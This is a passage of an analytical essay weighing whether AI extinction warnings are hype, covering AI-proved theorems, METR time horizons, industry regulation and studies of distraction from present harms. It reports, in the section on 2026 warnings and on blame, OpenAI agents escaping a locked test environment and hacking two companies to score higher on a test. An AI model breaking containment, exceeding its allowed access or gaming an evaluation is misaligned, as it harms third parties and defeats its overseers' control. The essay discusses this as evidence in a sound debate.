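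The chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after a limited number of looks at its input is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, and stop when little variation is left. So a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

The company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice. The proof uses ideas from earlier human work, including that of Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explained that he believed the proof before he understood it because Lean had certified it and human experts had already gone through it. A Stanford team among these experts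 had proved a special case only that August.

The invariant subspace problem is older. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers sends some line into itself, and mathematicians use this to break transformations into simpler parts. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting for much of quantum physics, similarly sends some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

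The history of the invariant subspace problem makes it hard to regard Claude's proof as a repetition of its training data. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo, who had found a counterexample in a more general kind of space in the 1980s, argued in 2023 that Hilbert spaces do not allow one. Claude did have help from an OpenAI result on a related, easier question. It read the construction in that result on 5 November, while working on the problem, and had the proof nine days later. But it had to change the construction in an essential way, by coupling copies of a block through small perturbations, whereas OpenAI's version had kept the blocks separate.

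In this case, outsiders have also checked whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers. The auditors unpacked every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. When they deleted the condition that the subspace be closed, without which the theorem is false, the altered proof failed, as it should have.

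Individual theorems are weak evidence of how broad a system's abilities are. METR's time horizons are a more systematic measure. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, scores the results automatically and has people check suspicious successes for cheating. A curve fitted to the scores gives the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing.

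In January 2026 the longest horizon on record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she judged her forecast much too low. METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

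METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human programmers really needed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, and that models do substantially worse when the scoring considers the work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests. This is a reason for caution, but it has nothing to do with projection, since the fuller assessment was less favourable to the models than the automatic one.

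### Brute search and added components

One way to discount these results is to call them brute search. El Comercio's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026) reports a milder version of this view about an OpenAI model that settled a form of the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The model proved that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it, but experts saw no leap of creativity in the solution. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) puts the computing cost of the 166-page solution at $15 million or more, and notes that all of it rested on an approach pioneered by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

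The systems cannot have found the proofs by brute search in the literal sense of trying every possibility. If each of 200 steps offered only ten candidates, there would be 10²⁰⁰ candidate proofs, far more than all the computers on Earth could try. The systems may well try very many promising possibilities and discard the failures. The table above shows how much judgement they would need in choosing those possibilities for this to work.

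Even if the description is right, whether it lowers the risk depends on what happens when an attempt fails. A wrong proof in mathematics wastes some electricity and harms nobody, whereas a failed attempt to seize control of a government would alert everyone. A system that succeeds only by trying 100,000 times is therefore much less frightening outside mathematics than within it. This part of the objection is useful, but it doesn't cover every dangerous task. An attacker can spend all night trying to break into a copy of some software on a private machine, where failures alert nobody and it is easy to tell whether a break-in worked. The expense of so many attempts also offers some protection, but only against people who can't pay, and computing prices tend to fall.

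Another reply is that the credit belongs to the software around the language model, not to the model itself. Physical Superintelligence used its own research system, and Aaronson writes that he does not know how much this system contributed compared with the model. METR also runs each model inside a program that gives it tools and manages its turns. Mitchell's title makes a similar distinction, since it does not apply the name "stochastic parrot" to "AI" as a whole. Bender argues more broadly in the encyclopedia article that products sold as AI, such as chess programs, protein predictors and chatbots, are separate systems built for separate purposes, and that lumping them together creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything.

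This reply may succeed as a defence of step 1. When a checker catches a model's errors, the success of the combination doesn't prove that the model understands anything. Bender is also right that a protein predictor's success is no evidence about chatbots. But step 3 is about what today's technology can do, and people who run a company or plan an attack will use the whole system. The reply can even make the risk look greater, because if a checker and a few tools can turn an unreliable text generator into a system that settles famous open problems, the generator's known failings are poor evidence about what somebody could build with it next month.

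Some additions help less than their makers hope. In the 2024 lecture Bender dismissed systems that look up documents before answering, saying that "papier-mâché of good data is still papier-mâché". Looking things up gives a model better material, but the model can still misuse it. A proof checker or a test suite, by contrast, rejects wrong results. So the reply about components, like the reply about search, depends on whether a computer can recognise success at the task.

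### Whether language models are a stage on the way

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that language models won't lead to anything dangerous. This part of step 3 is a forecast about technology and needs separate support. The title of Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" alludes to the worry behind the forecast, that researchers can climb steadily for years and turn out to be on the wrong hill. Rising scores show that researchers are making progress, but not that their approach can take them far enough.

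Even if models do not understand, the forecast does not follow. A technology can contribute to a dangerous successor without sharing its properties. It might be one component of the successor, or it might do part of the research that leads to it. There is some evidence for the second possibility. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study from November suggesting that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic twice as fast. If so, language models could help produce a quite different kind of system by writing the code for it.

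The same article contains the best evidence on the other side. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised. Training by reward works well where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Progress could therefore slow sharply once the checkable tasks run out.

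That is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on the idea of a stochastic parrot, since someone who believed that models understand every word could also make it. The rest of step 3 depends more on that idea. If the models do understand, the reason for saying that they cannot cause a catastrophe no longer holds, and some of the supposed projection is accurate perception.

Bender asked in 2024, according to The Student Life, whether any other field of science or technology judges "what's happening now based on an imagined future". She was objecting, fairly, to AI companies that excuse their products' present faults by pointing to what is coming. But other fields do judge the present by its likely consequences, and often have to. Epidemiologists facing a few dozen cases of a new disease care mainly about how quickly the number doubles. If METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it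 would grow about tenfold in a year, from one working week to ten, though nobody knows that it will. Predicting that language models are a dead end also means imagining a future, and Cotra's experience suggests that cautious forecasts have recently been too low.

### What follows if step 3 fails

Aaronson writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. Now that this has happened, in 2026, he has no patience with what he calls a "neverending shell game", in which people dismiss each new achievement and name another that would really impress them. His complaint is fair to anyone who treated the claim that models lack understanding as a forecast and then kept changing the forecast, but it doesn't apply to those who treat the claim as a matter of definition.

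His milestones were signs that a powerful technology was arriving, however, and how dangerous the technology is remains a separate question. The estimate that Carlsmith published in 2021 shows how much else is involved. He multiplied the probabilities he gave to his six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

The first number in the estimate, 0.65, is the probability that people will be able to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness by 2070. Success at proofs and programming tasks is evidence mainly about this number, and it doesn't settle it, because a system can prove theorems without understanding who holds power over whom. Raising the number to 1 would increase the total from about 5% to about 8%. Any further increase would require changing the other numbers, which represent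 the incentives to use such systems, the difficulty of giving them the right aims, the chance that they seek power in harmful ways, the chance that people fail to stop them, and how bad the outcome would be.

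## Whether talk of extinction is hype that serves AI companies

Step 4 combines the claims that talk of extinction overstates what AI systems can do, that it benefits companies, and that it shifts blame from people to machines. A critic who accepts step 4 would dismiss even Carlsmith's 5% as hype. Critics usually infer step 4 from step 3, reasoning that since the machines could not wipe anyone out, the warnings must have some other purpose. If step 3 is wrong, that inference fails, but step 4 might still be true for other reasons.

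### The case in *The AI Con*

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact", and call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of supposedly world-ending technology and too distracted to notice daily harms.

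They define hype as exaggerating the importance of something that people must buy or invest in before they miss out. They argue that AI hype depends on worst-case scenarios as well as rosy ones, because both make the technology's makers look powerful. By their figures, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all venture capital invested that quarter.

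Bender repeated the argument to the BBC in spring 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental destruction and exploited workers.

Bender and Hanna are right that p(doom) is not a measurement. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, and a method that produces both 0 and 90% in one room is unreliable. But these problems are as much a reason to distrust an estimate of 0 as an estimate of 90%.

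### Whether the warnings overstate what AI can do

Within step 4, the charge of overstatement relies most on the denial that language models understand. Bender and Hanna write that companies profit by persuading people that software can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". If they mean that the software will fail at such things, then warnings about its power are exaggerated. But this argument is unavailable to anyone who grants that the models understand, and it also fails if the models succeed without understanding, as they have with famous theorems and week-long programming tasks. If Bender and Hanna mean only that nothing a program does should count as judgement, their claim doesn't limit what a program can do.

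Many of the critics' examples concern systems that did less than promised. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model that it promoted as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems. The demonstration lasted three days, during which scientists shared examples of citations it had fabricated. In 2023 a professor at Texas A&M University asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed its answer and gave the whole class incomplete grades. These cases are good evidence against optimistic advertising but weaker evidence against the warnings about extinction, most of which concern later and stronger systems.

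Some frightening stories about AI are exaggerated too. In a well-known one, GPT-4 tricks a worker into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told this story in GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's training and failures, but left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. The article suggests that such stories are the best advertising a company could have. The omission would be just as misleading if GPT-4 had understood every word, so this complaint doesn't depend on whether language models are stochastic parrots.

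It is fair to call a claim "unsubstantiated" when outsiders can't check it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so capable, most people had to take the company's word for it. On 30 November, Anthropic gave outsiders more to work with when it announced that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that experts considered the attack impractical because it needs too much computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. It took specialists to establish that the claim had some substance but was less frightening than it first sounded.

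### How fear might pay

Warning people that a product might kill them is an unusual way to sell it, but Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes such warnings as a strategy that differs from the one cigarette makers used. In December 1953, cigarette company executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, they sowed doubt about a present danger, whereas AI companies fill the debate with future ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a similar argument, that executives' talk of danger helps their companies avoid regulation. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, holds nearly the opposite view, that the big companies want regulation because they can afford it and their smaller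 rivals cannot.

The evidence so far doesn't show which of these accounts is right. VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight in September 2026. We would expect this whether the warnings held regulators off or the companies sincerely asked for laws and didn't get them, and eleven weeks is a short time for Congress to act. The warnings do not seem to have won the companies much goodwill. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability", and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

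There is better evidence, from Anthropic itself, that a reputation for caution helps with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. He presents this as a virtue because rivals then copy the practice, but it is also a commercial advantage.

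Talk of extinction can benefit AI companies whether or not language models understand anything. An investor excited by a machine that might overpower humanity would probably stay interested if the machine turned out to understand its instructions. But the benefit alone doesn't make a warning hype. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from talk of fires, and fires are a real danger. The benefit also doesn't show that the speaker is lying. Bender and Hanna accept that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but argue that what matters is that it sells.

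### When a speaker's interest matters

A speaker's vested interest is a good reason to give their word less weight. The calculation from the previous section, about chatbots that seem to have minds, also applies to warnings. A warning's weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real (odds of 1 to 9) and hears a warning from one of two hypothetical speakers.

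| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from fear | 60% | 50% | about 12% |
| A scholar who gains nothing | 60% | 10% | 40% |

The company's warning is almost no evidence of danger, but it doesn't lower the listener's estimate either. If the company were certain to warn whether or not the danger was real, the estimate would stay at 10%. The warning would count against the danger only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger. So a critic who proves that companies profit from fear has removed a piece of evidence for the danger without providing any against it. Concluding that a claim is false because the people making it profit from it is a fallacy, a form of the ad hominem argument.

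A speaker's stake in a claim also doesn't matter when others can check the reasons given for it. Readers can follow Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot without trusting him, and a proof that passes a checker is valid even if an AI company published it. Likewise, the fact that the critics Bender and Hanna had a book to sell is not an objection to anything in it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) compares Amodei's words with his conduct. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. He concludes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". That is good evidence about Amodei's priorities but weaker evidence about the danger, because Amodei has a reason to keep building AI even if he fears it. He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful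 AI first, and that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices. His decision to keep building is consistent with those beliefs, but also with only wanting the money.

### Who warned in 2026

In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had got out of a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry might have to pace development.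 Few marketing departments would choose to announce that their company's product had hacked other businesses, though a cynic could still call this advertising because it makes the product sound powerful.

A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August.

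The letter is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and many other signatories presumably own shares in their employers. Signing also required little sacrifice, because the letter calls for mechanisms that governments and companies could use later, not for a slowdown now, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Still, more than a thousand signatures are hard to explain as a script that a few executives wrote for investors. VandeHei and Allen also cite a November report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed it was no longer safe to release their companies' strongest internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that report and disclosed that Anthropic had made a small but real sacrifice by delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

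Academics have less to sell than AI companies do. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warn about extinction, were at Schumer's forum. Bender and Hanna mention both men but don't explain how the sales motive would apply to them. University researchers can gain attention and grants from an alarming warning, but a wish to sell chatbots can't explain what they say. Their agreement should still count for less than the same number of independent opinions, since many of them rely on the same few arguments about misalignment.

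### The charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September Amodei published the first part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced growth. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading lab, that industry and democratic governments govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China.

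Karpf doubted that such evaluators would restrain anybody. He argued that banks put up with supervisors because the government requires them, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR, one of Amodei's suggested evaluators, understaffed and not meaningfully independent. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

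The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Two months later Amodei asked for legislation, arguing that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. His outline included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help develop the next one. He still rejected a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable". On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Legislation would address Karpf's complaint that evaluators lack enforcement power, but not his complaint that the industry is shaping its own rules.

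Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms bend regulation to their own advantage. He argued that a big lab with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models cannot. He is right about the arithmetic, since a $10 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and all of it for one that takes in $10 million.

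How far the objection applies depends on which models a law covers. Amodei's outline is for the most advanced systems, and lawmakers could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's argument concerns the remedy and would be just as strong if the models understood language. A rule can enrich the company that proposed it and still address a real danger. Karpf also suspects that Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, but unlike Sacks, he concludes that the government should enforce its own rules and hold companies liable for harm.

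### Ideology, and systems that nobody can test

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer an explanation based more on belief than on profit. Their 2024 paper traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would match or surpass general human intelligence, to seven overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their argument that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, retain some of its prejudices, and have motivated much of the funding for AGI. On this account, the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction are "two sides of the same coin".

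In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation between the two authors, Gebru recalls someone telling her more than ten years earlier that even a tiny chance of a superintelligence destroying humanity made preventing it the most important thing to do. She says that people who thought this way were then on the fringe of the field and that many researchers laughed at them. The companies may have profited from the fear since, but they didn't invent it, which makes it harder to explain as a sales technique.

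In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Even if the history is right, an idea's origin does not show whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which works regardless of its origin.

The paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't rely on this history. Bender and Hanna approve of using machine learning to show radiologists which parts of a scan need a closer look. The makers of such software can collect scans with known diagnoses, decide how many missed tumours are acceptable and count the misses, because the software's purpose determines what to test and what counts as failure. The makers of a system meant for any task have no such list of cases or standard. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design appropriate tests for a system like that, and that engineers should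 build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

One reply is that people already manage general-purpose machines by testing one use at a time. For example, regulators approve the software in a pacemaker without approving computers in general. But this works only if someone controls how the machine is used, and a chatbot's customers can use it for something untested at any time.

The engineering argument doesn't depend on whether a system understands anything. Even an employee who understood everything would have to pass separate tests before flying a plane or removing an appendix. The argument also gives no reassurance about extinction, because nobody can show that a system won't cause a catastrophe if it can't be tested for safety. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing with colleagues in *Science*, argue that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that "cannot be safely tested".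 Gebru and Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn about extinction, are therefore closer on testing than the dispute over hype suggests.

### Who is to blame

Gebru and Torres argue that describing AI systems as humanlike helps organisations avoid accountability for exploiting workers and deceiving users. They add that a company can call itself an "AI safety" organisation while making unsafe products and gathering power. The July incident shows how wording can shift accountability. Saying "the agents escaped and hacked two companies" puts the blame on the software. It is equally accurate to say that OpenAI ran its agents in an environment that failed to contain them, and that two other companies were harmed as a result.

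OpenAI would be no less responsible if the agents had understood exactly what they were doing. Employers often have to pay for damage their staff cause at work, even though the staff understand what they are doing, and a dog's owner can't avoid liability by arguing that the dog had a mind of its own. The argument for accountability therefore still holds if the models understand.

Holding AI companies responsible is compatible with worrying about misalignment. Even if a system turns out to be misaligned, its makers chose how to train it, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. The law often holds manufacturers responsible for defects they never intended. In a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety warned of a catastrophe and attributed the risk to the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems" before solving the problems of alignment and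 safety (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

The risk of extinction justifies stricter accountability than ordinary harms do. Liability deters a company by making it pay for damage afterwards, but a company can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion risks causing $100 trillion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit deters it only as much as if the damage were $1 trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Lawmakers who take the risk seriously therefore have reason to impose duties that apply beforehand, such as audits and disclosure. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also argued for disclosure, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

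Companies can also blame their competitors, or China, for their own decision to keep building. Axios describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a slower race but none wants to slow down alone. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected this kind of blame-shifting in 2023, when they described the race as a series of decisions made for profit. People who fear extinction have at least as much reason to reject it.

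## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

Step 5, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms, has an empirical form and a moral form. The empirical claim is that newspapers, funders and legislators do less about discrimination or labour exploitation than they would have done if nobody had warned about extinction. The moral claim is that they ought not to make that trade. Either can be true without the other. The trade could be real but justified, just as few people would blame a fire brigade for leaving a burning shed to save a hospital. Someone could also think that present harms should come first while accepting that warnings about extinction have so far taken nothing from them.

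Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, describe the dispute as partly a contest over how society distributes resources, and say that nightmare scenarios must not "strategically distract from more immediate concerns". They also write that a civilisation can tackle more than one problem at a time, which suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) describes a letter in which Timnit Gebru and 15 others objected that technology executives had defined media coverage of AI's dangers, while the harms fell disproportionately on the signatories' own communities. Their objection is about who gets heard, so it would stand even if total attention to present harms had grown.

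### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the empirical claim from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In their version, the first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
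- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms of today's AI. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to check the paper's evidence rather than rely on its verdict.

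The paper reports that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but finds no evidence that warnings caused the increase. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the increase and the warnings. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives are prominent in policy discussions in many industries, not only AI, and that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. They concede that executives who lobby for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they attribute this to ordinary commercial behaviour, which would continue even if nobody mentioned extinction.

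Their evidence about how companies frame the discussion is weaker. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators. The first example shows that a company will respond to a scandal about present harm, but it could still prefer to talk about the distant future the rest of the time.

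They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but concern about catastrophic risk may still have drawn some attention away from them, since legislators also spent time on the bill that was vetoed.

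Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger of a technology can increase attention to its other dangers. They cite steady or rising Google searches on AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. For example, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but allow that some distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove toxic text from training data, which someone worried about a takeover may consider pointless.

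The verdict is a fair summary of the evidence they had, but their formal version requires critics to show all four effects, when a single route by which money or attention moves would be enough. Rising interest in AI ethics doesn't rule out distraction either. If searches doubled when they would otherwise have tripled, talk of extinction would have drawn a good deal of attention away from the subject.

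### An experiment with headlines

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least for individual readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online studies from 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not style.

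Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or the size of their impact. The table shows the average change in these ratings among people who had read about existential risk, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | First result | Result in June |
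|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last three rows would be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in May. It narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June study. In February, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

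*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The studies measured what people thought after reading five headlines, not after years of coverage, and participants could give both kinds of harm the highest score. The experiments didn't test people who have to choose between the two, such as a legislator with time for one hearing, a foundation with one grant to award or an editor with one free page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether it occurs in funding, regulation and agenda-setting. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and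 colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

A different study suggests that people who campaign about extinction from AI may help their own cause by publicising present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when a message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, so they know the problem at first hand but also have a stake in the findings.

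### Newspapers, legislatures and budgets

Extinction does not appear to dominate news coverage of AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%.

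One figure supports the critics. Environmental harm, the 2021 paper's first complaint, appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about existential risk than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8% of articles) and less about the environment (0.7% against 2.4%). This could mean that existential risk displaced environmental coverage, or only that right-leaning outlets usually take little interest in environmental stories. The study pools almost three years of coverage, so it can't show whether one subject displaced another. It also leaves out many articles behind paywalls and counts a passing mention the same as a front-page story. GPT-4o sorted the articles and made many errors in some categories.

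*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses a different classification. It found that 20% of American articles dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category includes ordinary malfunctions, so the figure does not show that extinction received a much larger share of coverage. In left-leaning outlets, the articles in this category were mostly about chatbots with weak safeguards, while in right-leaning outlets they were mostly about the annihilation of humankind.

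American state legislatures show a similar balance. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies. Of these, 8.3% dealt with AI safety or the most advanced models, while 30.1% dealt with high-risk automated decisions, employment or health. California and New York did adopt laws on catastrophic risk in September and December 2025, after Swoboda and colleagues had written their paper. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 AI laws enacted by states in 2025 and another 109 in the first half of 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. By July 2026, only Illinois was close to adopting another safety law for advanced models.

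Brennen also reports a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection", which worries critics of the extinction debate. Colorado, which had passed a broad law in 2024, cut it back severely. The people who weakened these protections mostly thought that governments were worrying about AI too much, so the known causes don't support the argument that legislators had turned from discrimination to catastrophe. Gluck and colleagues attribute the resistance to laws like Colorado's to industry and free-market groups, who warned that regulation would stifle innovation. Brennen also cites pressure from the federal government, which in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

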